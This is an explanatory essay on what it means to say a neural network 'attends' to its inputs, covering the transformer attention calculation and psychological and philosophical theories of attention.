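# What it means to say that a neural network attends to its inputs

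## How does the attention mechanism in a neural network work?

In machine learning, attention is a calculation that a neural network uses to combine several lists of numbers into one. Each list represents an item, such as a word in a sentence or a patch of a photograph. The network computes a weight for each item, multiplies the item's list by that weight, and adds up the results. Most current language models use this calculation, and people who build or write about them often say that a model "attends to" a word or an image region. People agree on the arithmetic, but they use the phrase to make quite different claims, and much of the argument over what attention reveals about a model comes from switching between those claims.

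A token is a word or piece of a word, and software splits text into tokens before a network processes it. The network represents each token as a vector, which is a list of numbers, often several hundred long. A layer is one stage of calculation that takes in vectors and produces new ones. A trained parameter is a number inside the network that training adjusted in many small steps to improve the outputs, and that stays fixed afterwards. Engineers often call parameters "weights" too, which is confusing because an attention weight is not a parameter. The network computes attention weights anew for every input, so the same word can get a weight of 0.9 in one sentence and 0.01 in the next.

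### From translation to the transformer

Attention was first used in language processing to fix a problem in machine translation. Neural translation systems of the time had an encoder that read the source sentence and a decoder that wrote the translation. The encoder passed the decoder a single vector, which was the same length whether the sentence had five words or fifty. In *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate*, Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio (2014) suspected that this vector was why translations got worse as sentences got longer. Their system instead kept one vector for each source word, and the decoder computed a new weighted sum of all these vectors before producing each word of the translation.

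In SuperDataScience's *Attention, World Models and the Future of AI, with Prof. Kyunghyun Cho*, Cho says that a team at Google had built a similar translator and ran it on eight graphics processors. The Montreal group was using one, so it needed a better algorithm. Bahdanau, then an intern, came in one morning and explained the idea step by step. Three or four days later, the group could see that it worked. On BLEU, a score for how closely a machine's translation matches human ones, the old design reached 17.8 and the new one 26.8 when both were trained on sentences of up to 50 words. The new design scored 21.5 even when trained only on sentences of up to 30 words.

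The 2014 paper by Bahdanau and colleagues mostly describes the mechanism as alignment (which source word goes with which word of the translation) and as a "soft" search. It mentions attention when explaining the weighted sum: "The decoder decides parts of the source sentence to pay attention to." Bahdanau and colleagues were thinking of retrieval. The encoder no longer had to squeeze a whole sentence into one vector, and the decoder could draw on different parts of the sentence for different words. Their argument does not rely on psychology. They also wrote that each weight reflects the importance of its source position for generating the next word, which is more than the arithmetic supports. The weight sets a position's share in a sum, and how much that share matters depends on what the rest of the network does with the sum.

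The psychological reading of "attention" arrived early, through computer vision, where the word had older associations, rather than through the translation paper. *Attention, Please! A Survey of Neural Attention Models in Deep Learning* (Correia and Colombini, 2021) traces computational models of attention back to the 1980s, and many of those models borrowed from theories of how people search a scene. Five months after the translation paper, *Show, Attend and Tell* (Xu, Ba and colleagues, 2015) applied the translation method to image captions and introduced it by referring to the human visual system.

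The 2014 translator added attention to a network that still read its sentence one word at a time. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) dropped the word-by-word reading and introduced the transformer, a network in which only attention relates one position to another. In the older design, information passing between two distant words has to be preserved through every step in between. An attention layer links any two positions directly, and the hardware can process all positions of a training sentence at once. The larger of the paper's two models scored 28.4 BLEU on English-to-German translation, more than two points above the best earlier systems, after three and a half days of training on eight processors. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025), a standard textbook, now calls the transformer the standard architecture for large language models.

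The title "Attention Is All You Need" (2017) slightly overstates attention's role, because each layer of a transformer also contains a feedforward network, which processes each position separately. But since everything else in a transformer works on one position at a time, only attention can pass content from one token's vector to another's.

### The calculation, step by step

Jurafsky and Martin use a sentence that begins "The chicken didn't cross the road because it". The pronoun refers to the chicken if the sentence ends with "was too tired" and to the road if it ends with "was too wide". A model that reads from left to right has not seen the ending when it reaches "it", so a useful vector for "it" at that point should contain information about both nouns. A single attention component, called an attention head, adds that information to the vector.

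The head contains three matrices (tables) of trained parameters. It multiplies a token's vector by each matrix to produce three new, usually shorter vectors, called the query, key and value. The query represents the token when the head is updating its vector. The key represents it when other tokens might draw on it, and the value is the content it contributes if they do. Every token gets all three because every token has each of these roles.

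To update "it", the head compares the query of "it" with the key of each token so far, including "it". The head compares two vectors by taking their dot product, which means multiplying them number by number and adding up the products. For example, the dot product of (1, 2) and (3, 1) is 1×3 + 2×1 = 5. A higher dot product means a closer match. The head then divides each dot product by the square root of the number of entries in the key to get the similarity score.

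Scores can be any size, positive or negative. A function called softmax turns them into shares: it raises the constant *e* (about 2.718) to the power of each score and divides each result by the total. The shares are the attention weights. They are all positive and they sum to 1. Finally the head multiplies each token's value vector by the token's weight and adds the products. Vaswani and colleagues write the whole procedure in one line, for all tokens at once:

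$$\mathrm{Attention}(Q,K,V)=\mathrm{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^{T}}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V$$

Here $Q$, $K$ and $V$ are the queries, keys and values stacked into matrices, $QK^{T}$ contains the dot product of every query with every key, and $d_k$ is the number of entries in each key vector.

For example, suppose three items have scores of 2, 1 and 0, and their values are the single numbers 10, 0 and −10 instead of vectors.

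| Item | Score | *e* to the score | Attention weight | Value | Weight × value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 7.39 | 0.67 | 10 | 6.65 |
| B | 1 | 2.72 | 0.24 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 0 | 1.00 | 0.09 | −10 | −0.90 |
| Total | | 11.11 | 1 | | 5.75 |

The output is about 5.75, a weighted average that matches none of the three items' values. Item B adds nothing to the sum because its value is 0, but it still takes a quarter of the weight away from the other two items. Without it, the output would be about 7.62.

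The same example shows why the scores are divided by $\sqrt{d_k}$. In the original transformer a key has 64 numbers, so the divisor is 8. If the numbers in the query and the key vary independently around 0 with a variance of 1, the dot product of query and key has a variance of 64 and a typical size of about 8. Raw scores of 16, 8 and 0 would then be plausible, and softmax would give the first item more than 0.999 of the weight. Dividing these scores by 8 gives the 2, 1 and 0 in the table. Vaswani and colleagues suspected that such lopsided weights stall training, because training relies on how small changes to the parameters affect the result, and in that range those changes have almost no effect.

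Softmax gives every item with a finite score a weight above 0. In a model that writes text from left to right, the designers block all later positions by setting their scores to minus infinity, which softmax turns into a weight of 0. Because the weights must sum to 1, an item's weight can fall without any change in its own score if another item's score rises.

The 2014 translator differed from this in two details. It computed its scores with a small neural network instead of the dot product, and it had no separate keys and values, so it used one vector per source word for both the comparison and the sum. In *Attention and Memory in Deep Learning*, a lecture at University College London, Graves presents these as variations on one template, which can use any set of weights over some values.

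### Choosing one item or blending them all

A network could instead treat the weights in the table as probabilities, draw one item at random, and pass on only that item's value. It would then output 10 about two times in three, 0 about one time in four, and −10 about one time in eleven. Xu and colleagues built image-captioning networks of both kinds. Their "hard" attention samples one image region for each word of the caption, and their "soft" attention takes the weighted sum over all regions. The soft output, 5.75 here, is the average that the hard version would approach over many draws.

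Soft attention is easier to train than hard attention. A small change in a weight changes soft attention's blend of inputs only slightly, so the ordinary training method, which traces the effect of each parameter on the error, works without modification. That method can't trace effects through the random choice in hard attention, which needs a less direct method from reinforcement learning, in which the network tries choices and training strengthens the ones that turned out well. The type of attention made little difference to the captions. On the largest of three image collections, hard attention scored higher on one version of BLEU (25.0 against 24.3), and soft attention scored higher on another measure, METEOR (23.9 against 23.0).

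The attention in a standard transformer is soft. *Attention and Augmented Recurrent Neural Networks* (Olah and Carter, 2016) explains that with soft attention the network focuses everywhere, "just to different extents", so it has to process every item at every step, however small the item's weight. Only hard attention selects some items and leaves out the rest, which is closer to the everyday meaning of "attention".

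Attention mechanisms also differ in where the queries, keys and values come from. In translation and captioning, the queries come from the part of the network that generates the text, and the keys and values come from a separate input, the source sentence or the image. In self-attention, all three come from the same sequence, so each token's vector takes in information from the other tokens. The original transformer used self-attention within the source sentence and within the translation so far, and attention from the translation to the source. Language models that simply continue a text use only self-attention.

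With self-attention, the phrase "attending to an input" is imprecise. In the first layer, the attention weights apply to vectors for the tokens themselves, but in later layers they apply to vectors that earlier layers have already mixed. By then, the vector at the position of "road" may contain a good deal of information about the chicken, so a weight on that position is a weight on the mixture. Something similar was true even in 2014, because the encoder's vector for each source word summarised the whole sentence, with an emphasis on the neighbouring words.

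### Heads, layers and the residual path

A single weighted sum per layer blurs information from different positions by averaging it. Vaswani and colleagues therefore ran eight heads in parallel in each attention component. Each head has its own matrices and so its own queries, keys, values and weights. Token vectors in their base model have 512 numbers, and each head uses vectors of 64. The component then joins the eight outputs end to end and multiplies them by one more trained matrix, which mixes them into a single vector of 512. In their tests, a single large head scored 0.9 BLEU lower than the best setting, and 32 very small heads scored slightly lower than eight.

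Layers are stacked, each taking the previous layer's output as its input. The original transformer had six in its encoder and six in its decoder, and Jurafsky and Martin give a range of 12 to 96 or more for language models. Even in the original, the phrase "the model's attention" is ambiguous. The encoder has 48 heads, and the decoder, with two attention components per layer, has 96. Translating one sentence therefore produces 144 separate tables of weights, and a token can get nearly all the weight in one table and nearly none in another.

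The network adds the heads' output to the token's existing vector, then does the same with the output of the feedforward network. Each token's vector therefore has its own path from the bottom of the stack to the top, called the residual path or residual stream, and the components read from it and add to it. Attention weights describe only what a head adds to this path. If every head in a layer gave the token "it" a weight near 0 when updating "it", the old vector for "it" would still pass to the next layer.

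### The attention heatmap

Bahdanau and colleagues drew the weights as grids, with the English sentence along one side and the French translation along the other, and shaded each square from black for a weight of 0 to white for 1. Most of the bright squares lie along the diagonal because the two languages mostly keep the same word order. The phrase "European Economic Area" is an exception, since French reverses the order. The first French word, "zone", lines up with "Area", and the next two line up with "Economic" and then "European". In another sentence, the French article *l'* has weight on both "the" and "man", which makes sense because the form of a French article depends on the noun that follows. Cho recalls that another intern, Bart van Merriënboer, soon built a web page where visitors could type in a French sentence and see the attention pattern drawn between its words and those of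 the translation. He found it beautiful, and he thought such demonstrations gave researchers an intuition for how the algorithm works.

Attention weights take a little more work to draw for images. The captioning network of Xu and colleagues divides a photograph into a 14 by 14 grid of positions, each with its own vector, and computes 196 weights for every word of the caption, one per position. To display the weights, the researchers enlarged the grid sixteenfold, to the size of the photograph, and blurred it. The result is a soft bright patch that moves over the photograph from word to word and covers a frisbee at the word "frisbee".

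People understandably take these pictures of attention weights for a record of looking. The bright patch tends to fall where a person would look, and it resembles the output of an eye-tracker. Xu and colleagues write that the model learns to "fix its gaze" on salient objects and that the pictures show what the model "sees", with the quotation marks around "sees" their own. They also used the pictures to get an idea of why the network had made certain mistakes, such as a caption about a woman holding a clock. Six years later, *Attention Mechanisms in Computer Vision* (2021), a survey, repeated the idea without quotation marks, saying that attention lets users understand what the captioning model is focusing on and where. The reading also has some basis in how the network works, since the network multiplies by these weights when computing its output.

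But the heatmap leaves out parts of the network. Before the first word, the decoder receives the plain average of all 196 vectors, so even regions that stay dark throughout contribute to the caption. At each word, the soft version also multiplies the weighted sum by another number between 0 and 1. The heatmap doesn't show this number, which can turn the image's contribution up or down. The bright areas move partly because the designers penalised the soft version during training unless each region's weights added up to about 1 over the caption. Each vector also draws on an area of the photograph that overlaps heavily with its neighbours', so the edges of a bright patch mean little. None of this makes the heatmap wrong as a plot of weights, but only experiments can settle whether such a plot explains an output.

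### Three meanings of "attends to"

Saying that the captioning network attended to the frisbee may mean that the positions covering the frisbee got a large attention weight. Anyone with access to the network can check this if they know which component is meant, which in a transformer means the layer and the head. Whether a weight is large depends on how many positions there are. A weight of 0.05 is large among 196 positions, where an even split would give each about 0.005, but very small among three.

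Or the report may mean that the output is sensitive to the frisbee, so that a very slight change to those pixels changes the probabilities of the next word more than an equal change elsewhere would. This sensitivity is a derivative. Researchers can compute it for almost any neural network, even one with no attention components, which is why Graves speaks of "implicit attention". Even within one head, the output isn't always more sensitive to an item with a larger weight. In the worked example, raising item B's score slightly lowers the output at a rate of 1.41 per unit of score. For item C the rate is 1.42, though C has little more than a third of B's weight. C's value is much further from the blend, so a small shift of weight towards it moves the output further.

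The third meaning is psychological: the network does something like what a person does when paying attention. Correia and Colombini describe human attention as focusing selectively on one aspect of the available information while ignoring the rest. They quote the nineteenth-century psychologist William James, who wrote that attention "implies withdrawal from some things in order to deal effectively with others". Olah and Carter move from this meaning to the first within a few lines. They write that a person translating a sentence pays special attention to the word at hand, and that neural networks "can achieve this same behavior using attention". The formula only partly supports the comparison, because weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09 favour one item, but the other two still contribute to the head's output.

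## What do psychologists and philosophers mean by attention?

The line about withdrawal that Correia and Colombini quote comes from William James's *The Principles of Psychology* (1890), in a passage that begins "Everyone knows what attention is." James describes the mind taking possession, clearly and vividly, of one of several possible objects or trains of thought. His description includes selection, a kind of consciousness, and a purpose, which is to deal effectively with the thing selected. Nearly all later theorists agree that attention involves selection, but they disagree about whether it also needs that kind of consciousness or that purpose, and about what does the selecting.

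As early as 1896, the psychologist Karl Groos complained that the question "What is attention?" had no generally recognised answer, and the philosopher Wayne Wu (2024), in *Attention*, observes that this scepticism has lasted. James hoped to make attention less mysterious. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Attention*, he thought it might consist of two ordinary processes: adjusting the sense organs, and imagining in advance the thing to be perceived or done. He took an example from the physicist Hermann von Helmholtz, in which someone who plays a G on the piano, keeps its sound in mind and then plays a low C can hear the G as an overtone within the C.

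The philosopher F. H. Bradley argued in 1886 that no list of processes could define attention. In his view, any activity of body or mind counts as attention if an interest prompts it and it leaves the person engrossed in the result. Theorists still disagree about whether attention is the work of a particular part of the mind or a way in which many different parts can work.

### A filter, early or late

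In 1953 Colin Cherry played people a different stream of speech in each ear and asked them to repeat one stream aloud as they heard it. This set-up is called dichotic listening. People managed the task but could report little about the other stream beyond basic features such as its pitch and loudness.

Donald Broadbent explained such results in *Perception and Communication* (1958) with an idea from telephone engineering, that every channel has a limited capacity. He proposed two systems in series. A large system automatically registers the simple physical properties of everything that reaches the senses. A small system then identifies things and works out what they mean, but it can't process everything the large one registers. A filter between the two therefore blocks most of the input before the brain has worked out its meaning. Psychologists who followed Broadbent equated passing this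 bottleneck with receiving attention. Broadbent was more cautious and seldom used the word "attention" in the book. In 1982 he complained that theorists had made attention into "a mysterious asset or energy".

Neville Moray found in 1959 that people who were repeating one stream of speech could notice their own name in the other. A filter that blocks speech before its meaning is known should have blocked the name as well. In 1963 Deutsch and Deutsch proposed a late-selection theory, in which the brain fully processes everything it perceives, and selection determines only what reaches consciousness and working memory, the small store that keeps information available for current use.

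Each theory turned out to be partly right. The meaning of words that people ignore can affect how they respond afterwards, even when they don't know what the words were, so the brain must process some of that meaning. But attention also changes activity in the lateral geniculate nuclei, which relay signals from the eye to the visual cortex, so selection can't all happen late. Nilli Lavie's load theory accommodates both findings. A visually demanding task uses up most of a person's perceptual capacity, while an easy task leaves some over, which the brain uses to process irrelevant things. As the theory predicts, objects at the edge of view distract people less when the main task is visually demanding. If Lavie is right, the stage at which selection happens depends on the task, so attention is not a filter at one fixed stage.

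### A limited resource or a competition

In *Attention and Effort* (1973), Daniel Kahneman treated attention as mental effort, of which a person has a limited supply. Wu points out that attention might be the limited resource itself or something that uses it, as a car uses petrol. The two claims are hard to distinguish by experiment because both explain a drop in performance by a drop in the same resource. Many psychologists who write about limited capacity are committed only to the weaker claim, that attention uses the resource.

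The resource itself was also hard to identify. In the 1970s Ulric Neisser and his collaborators trained people until they could do two demanding tasks at once with little interference. Neisser concluded that the limit often comes from having only one body to coordinate, since nobody can look in two directions at once. *No one knows what attention is* (Hommel, Chapman and colleagues, 2019) describes how theorists accounted for other findings that didn't fit by adding more and more separate resources, until the theory no longer made systematic predictions.

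Robert Desimone and John Duncan proposed a different mechanism in 1995, which they called biased competition. The things a person sees compete for the same neurons, and a stronger response to one suppresses the response to another. The person's goals, or something conspicuous in the scene, can bias this competition. Wu illustrates this with the fable of a hungry donkey standing midway between two identical bales of hay. The donkey will starve unless something favours one bale, such as an arbitrary decision to go left or a ray of sunlight falling on the right-hand bale. The processing of the favoured bale then wins the competition in the donkey's brain and guides its movement.

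A competition can produce a single winner even when every competitor has all the resources it needs, so this kind of selection doesn't depend on scarcity. Desimone nevertheless continued to present the theory as an account of limited capacity. Researchers also disagree about which part of the process to call attention. Some say it is the signal that biases the competition. Others think any part of the competition can bias any other, so they attribute attention to the whole process rather than to one part of it.

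### Unison and priority

According to Christopher Mole's cognitive unison theory, a person attends to a task when all the mental processes relevant to it work on it together and none is being used for anything else. Attention belongs to these processes as a whole, just as unison belongs to an orchestra and not to any one player or section. Arithmetic and birdwatching involve different processes, so, as Bradley argued, no particular process has to be present every time someone attends.

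Mole's theory makes full attention rare, because some relevant process is usually occupied with something else. Mole accepts this and treats most cases as partial attention. Yair Levy objects that listening, for example, always takes some attention but can be done more or less attentively, which is hard to explain if attention proper requires complete unison. Mind-wandering is also a problem, because Mole defines attention by reference to a task, while Zachary Irving argues that a wandering mind attends to its thoughts even though nothing guides it from one to the next.

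Sebastian Watzl defines attention without reference to a task, as the process that orders a person's mental life by priority. Someone in a café may rank the conversation above the music and the music above an itch, and such rankings together order everything currently in mind. Prioritising may serve an action or relieve a bottleneck, but it need not do either. Watzl also argues that a mind without this ordering would have no perspective on the world, and he concludes that every conscious creature attends. Carolyn Jennings, however, has suggested that an expert completely absorbed in a performance is conscious without attending.

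The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents Watzl's account as the most general alternative to the bottleneck, but its generality makes it harder to apply. A printer's queue also puts items in order of priority. On Watzl's account, the printer does not attend because the items in its queue are not parts of a mental life. Anyone applying the account therefore has to settle first whether the system has a mind.

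### Selection for action

The printer is one of many things that select without attending. Wu gives the example of photoreceptors, the light-sensitive cells of the eye, which respond to particular wavelengths and pass the result on for further processing. *Attention as Selection for Action* (Wu, 2011) adds a machine that sorts gumballs by size and a single neuron that responds to one stimulus. A definition of attention as selection alone would include them all. This fault, counting cases as attention that are not, is called over-generation. The opposite fault, leaving out real cases, is under-generation. A definition that over-generates badly enough becomes permissive, meaning that nearly every system satisfies it and that saying so conveys almost nothing. Broad definitions in machine learning also risk becoming permissive.

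Wu's remedy is to bring back the purpose in James's description. Suppose that a football and a basketball lie in front of someone who can kick with either leg. That makes four possible kicks, of which the person can perform only one at a time, and nothing happens until one ball is linked to one leg. Wu calls this the Many-Many Problem, because many possible inputs face many possible responses. Selecting an input to guide a response solves the problem, and in Wu's view that selecting is what attention is. His 2014 book puts the account in one sentence:

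> Necessarily, S attends to X if and only if S selects X for action.

S is a subject, such as a person or an animal, and X is what S attends to. The "if" makes selection for action sufficient for attention, and the "only if" makes it necessary.

"Action" includes mental action. To recall the capital of Germany, a person has to select a memory about Germany rather than those about France. The selected item must guide the response, not merely trigger it. The subject must do the selecting, so a neuron can contribute to a person's attending but can't itself attend. Wu excludes reflexes because a reflex allows only one response to its stimulus. The definition doesn't depend on limited mental capacity. A mind that could work out all four kicks at once would still have to choose one, because the body can't perform them all.

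The definition also leaves out consciousness, which James considered essential. Wu's evidence comes from GY, a man with blindsight, who reports seeing nothing in part of his visual field but can make simple judgments about what is there. Robert Kentridge and his colleagues showed GY an arrow in the part he sees normally. The arrow pointed to a place in the blind part, where a disc sometimes appeared. GY never reported seeing a disc, but he responded faster when the arrow had pointed to the right place. Wu reasons that GY selected the place and the disc to guide his answer, and so attended to both without being conscious of the disc. Henry Taylor, in *Attention, Psychology and Pluralism*, notes that this result would be trivial if "attention" meant only the selection of information, since eye movements and early stages of vision were already known to select information unconsciously. Kentridge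 and his colleagues must have meant something narrower by the word.

Wu argues that psychologists rely on the sufficient half of his account whenever they run an experiment. Their working principle, as he states it, is that a subject who mentally selects a target to perform an experimental task attends to that target. Cherry's listeners selected words in order to repeat them. Someone searching for a red E among red Fs and green Es selects letters in order to check them. In some memory experiments, an arrow appears after a set of coloured circles has vanished, and the person selects the remembered circle it points to in order to judge whether its colour has changed. In each case the instructions tell people what to select, and their responses let the experimenter check that they did. Researchers have used the same approach with bees, crediting them with attention because they respond selectively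 to a location, even though bees have no neocortex, the part of the brain that most research on attention in primates examines.

From the same analysis, Wu derives a formula with four variables, in which a subject attends in a certain mode to a certain target for a certain response. In Cherry's experiment, the subject is the listener, the mode is hearing, the target is one stream of speech and the response is repeating it. When a loud bang makes someone turn round, the mode is also hearing, but the sound drives the selection rather than an intention. The formula sorts the kinds of attention that psychologists distinguish. It can also be used to test vague claims, because anyone who says that something attends should be able to specify all four variables.

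### A dilemma about what counts as a response

Denis Buehler argues in *A dilemma for 'selection-for-action'* (2018) that Wu's biconditional fails however one understands "action". He imagines someone watching traffic at night when a bright advertisement flashes. The advertisement captures the person's attention for an instant, without any eye movement, and then their attention returns to the traffic. The person has done nothing with the advertisement. If "action" has its ordinary, demanding meaning, Wu has to deny that the person attended to it, so his account leaves out a case of attention.

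Few psychologists would accept that denial, because captured attention is a standard subject of their research. Conspicuous stimuli draw attention within about 100 to 120 milliseconds, while directing it deliberately takes about 300. The fast response often interferes with what the person is trying to do, and people usually can't suppress it even when they know it will.

Wu accepts that capture is attention and replies that some response always follows. The person may turn towards the object, think about it, keep its image in mind, or become conscious of something previously unconscious. Buehler doubts that any of these must happen. Attention can shift while the body stays still, the person might forget the advertisement at once, and people can attend to things they never become conscious of, as Wu himself argues from the case of GY. Even when such responses occur, they seem to happen to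 the person rather than being something the person does.

Buehler then supposes that Wu is right and that these slight responses do count. The account now over-generates. Among the episodes that would qualify as attention are these:

- An unattended sight enters long-term memory.
- A sound that someone is not attending to makes them anxious.
- The flow of the scene across the eye adjusts the balance of a person who is walking.
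- A stored bias influences someone's conscious reasoning.

In each case, psychological processing links an input to a response, which is all the looser reading requires. Requiring only that a response be possible would not help, because many stimuli are available to guide action at any moment and people attend to few of them. Wu rejects that option too. Buehler allows that someone might find a notion of response that fits all and only the real cases of attention, but he thinks Wu has not supplied one.

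A permissive definition of action is a more serious problem for Wu's account than the advertisement is. Wu could concede that his account misses a few fleeting cases like the advertisement and still have a useful account of the rest. But if storing a sight in memory counts as acting on it, "selection for action" rules out little more than "selection" does.

### Judging circles without attending to them

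In later work, Wu defends only the claim that selecting something to guide a response is sufficient for attending to it. This avoids the problem of the advertisement, because he no longer claims that attention always involves a response. But because the condition is only sufficient, failing to meet it doesn't show that a subject isn't attending.

Buehler (2022), in *Seeing Circles*, also argues against this half. Wu had claimed that cognitive science is committed to it. Buehler replies that cognitive scientists allow that people can select something for a task without attending to it. His main example is a 2009 study by Joo and colleagues that uses the attentional blink. In a blink experiment, images flash past at about ten a second and people try to report two targets. They often miss the second target if it appears between roughly 200 and 600 milliseconds after the first. They rarely miss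 it when they are free to ignore the first, and the usual explanation is that the first target is still occupying their attention.

Joo and colleagues used a digit among letters as the first target. The second was a pair of displays full of circles, and people judged which display had the larger circles on average. They were right 69.0% of the time when they also had to identify the digit and 68.9% when they judged only the circles. The delay between the targets made no difference. The average size of the circles guided their answers even though, according to the usual explanation, their attention was elsewhere.

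Buehler supports this reading with recordings of brain activity. The N2pc is a small dip in the electrical signal at the back of the scalp, and researchers widely treat it as a sign that a person has selected something by attention. In a 2006 blink experiment by Dell'Acqua and colleagues, the first task was demanding, and the dip disappeared for the second target. Buehler acknowledges that, as far as he knows, nobody has made such recordings while people judge circles.

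In *Attention as Selection for Action Defended*, Wu replies that Joo and colleagues ruled out only focused attention, which is directed at a single object such as a letter. They wrote that people judge average size best in a "distributed attention mode", spread over the whole set. On this reading, the attentional blink does not affect distributed attention, so the study contains no selection without attention. Wu also points out that the N2pc is a difference between signals from the two sides of the head, so it appears only when the target lies to one side. The standard blink experiment shows everything at the centre, so it cannot produce an N2pc. If the N2pc were the test of attention, people in that experiment would not be attending to anything, even the targets they report.

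Wu's argument shows that the N2pc can't serve as a general test of attention. His reading of the circle study is plausible, but it leaves out that Joo and colleagues also described judgments of average size as immune to "depleted attentional resources". This suggests that they thought of attention as something that can run low, whereas Wu thinks of it as selecting a target to guide a response. People who judge the circles without using much of a limited resource are still selecting a target, so the study can count as evidence for either side, depending on what "attention" means.

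Other critics have offered everyday counterexamples. Watzl describes someone who comes home and switches on the light without paying any attention to the switch. Cat Saint-Croix describes people climbing stairs, who adjust each step to the height of the next without noticing. Wu answers that these people do attend, but automatically. He estimates from the rate of eye movements that a person makes about 61,000 to 184,000 a day, most of them unnoticed, so people are poor judges of when they are not attending. This is a good reason to be cautious about intuition, but if any unnoticed selection may be automatic attention, it is hard to say what could count as evidence against the account.

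To settle such cases, Wu appeals to the textbook definition of attention as selecting a target for further processing. Taken literally, that definition also covers the photoreceptors he excludes elsewhere. Only his additional requirement that the subject do the selecting rules them out.

### Doubts that attention is one thing

Taylor thinks it is a mistake to look for a single definition. He argues that psychologists use several concepts of attention and choose whichever suits the work at hand, much as biologists use several concepts of species. One is selecting information, as in the study of GY. Another is executive attention, which Michael Posner and Mary Rothbart define as resolving conflicts among thoughts, feelings and responses and use to explain self-control. A third is alerting, or staying highly sensitive to incoming stimuli, which is useful in studying attention deficit hyperactivity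 disorder.

One experiment measures executive attention, alerting and orienting separately. People see a row of arrows and report which way the middle one points. Researchers measure executive attention by the extra time people need when the surrounding arrows point the other way. They measure alerting by the time people save when a signal indicates when the row will appear, and orienting, which involves selection, by the time people save when a signal indicates where. Researchers can vary these conditions independently, so a person can show one kind of attention when the conditions for another are absent.

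Taylor's discussion also weakens Wu's argument from laboratory practice. Wu can find selection for a task in every experiment on attention, but he could find it in nearly every other psychological experiment too, because they all require people to select some information. Nobody concludes from experiments on memory that memory is a form of selection.

Other critics would drop the concept of attention. Britt Anderson titled a 2011 article "There is no such thing as attention". Hommel and colleagues cite the article for the warning that psychologists treat attention as a thing and then use it in circular explanations. For instance, a psychologist might say that a woman noticed a word because she attended to it, when the only evidence that she attended is that she noticed. Hommel and colleagues add that researchers use "attention" both for the bottleneck and for the mind's way of coping with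 it. Neuroscientists have argued for decades over whether the posterior parietal cortex, a region towards the back of the brain, handles attention or the intention to act. Hommel and colleagues take the failure to settle this as a sign that the two concepts don't correspond to separate processes.

They recommend dropping "attention" as the name of a system and studying how particular kinds of selection work. Their example starts with early vertebrates. An animal fleeing two threats can get away from both by averaging the two directions of escape, but an animal approaching two pieces of food will miss both if it averages, so its brain needs a circuit in which one target completely suppresses the other. Lampreys have circuits for approach and for escape in the tectum, part of the midbrain, and the human counterpart of the tectum helps direct gaze and attention. The withdrawal from some things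 to deal with others that James described could therefore have begun as part of steering, with no separate system for attention.

Wu also counts the vision scientist Ruth Rosenholtz among the sceptics, for "Visual attention in crisis" (2024). She and her colleagues had argued in 2012 that peripheral vision can explain how people perform in visual search, because it represents parts of a scene only by summary statistics. Psychologists had often explained slow searches by attention moving from one item to the next. If the limits of peripheral vision cause the slowness, psychologists can learn less about attention from those searches than they assumed.

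Wu answers the sceptics in *We know what attention is!* (2024). He grants that the common scientific claims about attention contradict one another when combined into a single theory, but maintains that the standard experiments share one conception of what attention does. This helps with the charge of circularity, because if attention is something a subject does, then it is the thing to be explained, and filters, competitions and brain circuits can explain it. Wu's argument does not answer Taylor, who can reply that psychologists also use "attention" for conflict resolution and alertness, neither of which is defined as selection.

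*What is attention?* (2021), by Yu, Richard Krauzlis and colleagues, keeps the word and defines it biologically as "the set of evolved brain processes that leads to adaptive and effective behavioral selection". Almost any process that helps an animal choose well among behaviours could belong to this set, but the definition limits attention to things with evolved brains. A bee can attend, but a system without an evolved brain can't, however closely its behaviour resembles a bee's. Wu's account instead limits attention to subjects with psychological states, and doesn't specify how those subjects must have come to exist.

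### What each account would require

The accounts set different conditions for saying that a system attends, and a system could meet some of them while failing others.

| Account | What a candidate system would need |
|---|---|
| Early filter | A stage that registers simple properties of all inputs, a smaller stage that works out meaning, and a filter between them |
| Late selection | Full processing of all inputs, followed by a limit on what reaches consciousness and working memory |
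| Limited resource | A limited supply that tasks draw on, so that more for one leaves less for another |
| Biased competition | Representations that suppress one another, and a goal or a conspicuous stimulus that tips the outcome |
| Cognitive unison | A task, and all the processes relevant to it working on it together |
| Priority structure | A mental life, and a process that puts its contents in order of priority |
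| Selection for action | A subject with several possible responses, whose psychological state about a target guides one of them |
| Taylor's pluralism | A stated concept of attention, and a test suited to it: selecting information, resolving conflict or staying alert |
| Hommel and colleagues | No general condition, only a description of each selection process and how it works |
| Yu and colleagues | An evolved brain, with processes that lead to adaptive choices of behaviour |

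## Does every neural network attend to its inputs?

In a 2020 lecture for DeepMind and University College London, Graves claimed that neural networks "always have implicit attention", meaning that they respond "more strongly to some parts of the data than others", whether or not a designer has given them an attention component. Explicit attention is a component that computes weights over items from the data and uses them to combine those items. In *Attention in Psychology, Neuroscience, and Machine Learning*, Lindsay (2020) wrote that researchers first built artificial neural networks without attention and added it later. Both can be right, because Lindsay defines attention as "the flexible control of limited computational resources", and a network can respond more strongly to some parts of the data without controlling anything or having limited resources.

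### The Jacobian

To see implicit attention "to a first approximation", Graves looks at the network's Jacobian. This is a table with a row for each output and a column for each input. Each entry is a derivative, the rate at which that output changes when that input changes very slightly and the others stay as they are. For outputs $y_1, \dots, y_m$ and inputs $x_1, \dots, x_k$, the entry in row $i$ and column $j$ is

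$$J_{ij}=\frac{\partial y_i}{\partial x_j}$$

If $J_{13}$ is 2, raising the third input by 0.01 raises the first output by about 0.02, and if it is −2, the output falls by about 0.02. People who draw the Jacobian usually ignore the signs of its entries and compare their sizes. In most networks the entries depend on which sentence or image the network is given, so a Jacobian describes how the network responds to that one sentence or image.

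Software can compute a whole row of the Jacobian in one backward pass, the procedure that training uses to trace errors back through the network. Graves mentions the shortcut of running this pass with the outputs in place of the errors. This adds up the rows of the Jacobian, each weighted by its output, to give one number per input.

Graves's first example is a network that plays Atari video games, from *Dueling Network Architectures for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Schaul and colleagues, 2015). It has convolutional layers, which apply the same small set of parameters at every position of the image, followed by two separate streams of ordinary layers. The value stream estimates how much reward the player can expect from the current situation, and the advantage stream estimates how much better or worse each possible action is than the others. Neither stream contains an attention component.

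For the racing game Enduro, Wang and colleagues computed how sensitive each stream's output was to every pixel and overlaid the result on the screen in red. The value stream was sensitive to the score and to the road, especially near the horizon, where new cars appear. The advantage stream was barely sensitive to the picture while the road was clear, because steering hardly mattered then, but it became sensitive to a car immediately ahead. Wang and colleagues call this sensitivity "paying attention".

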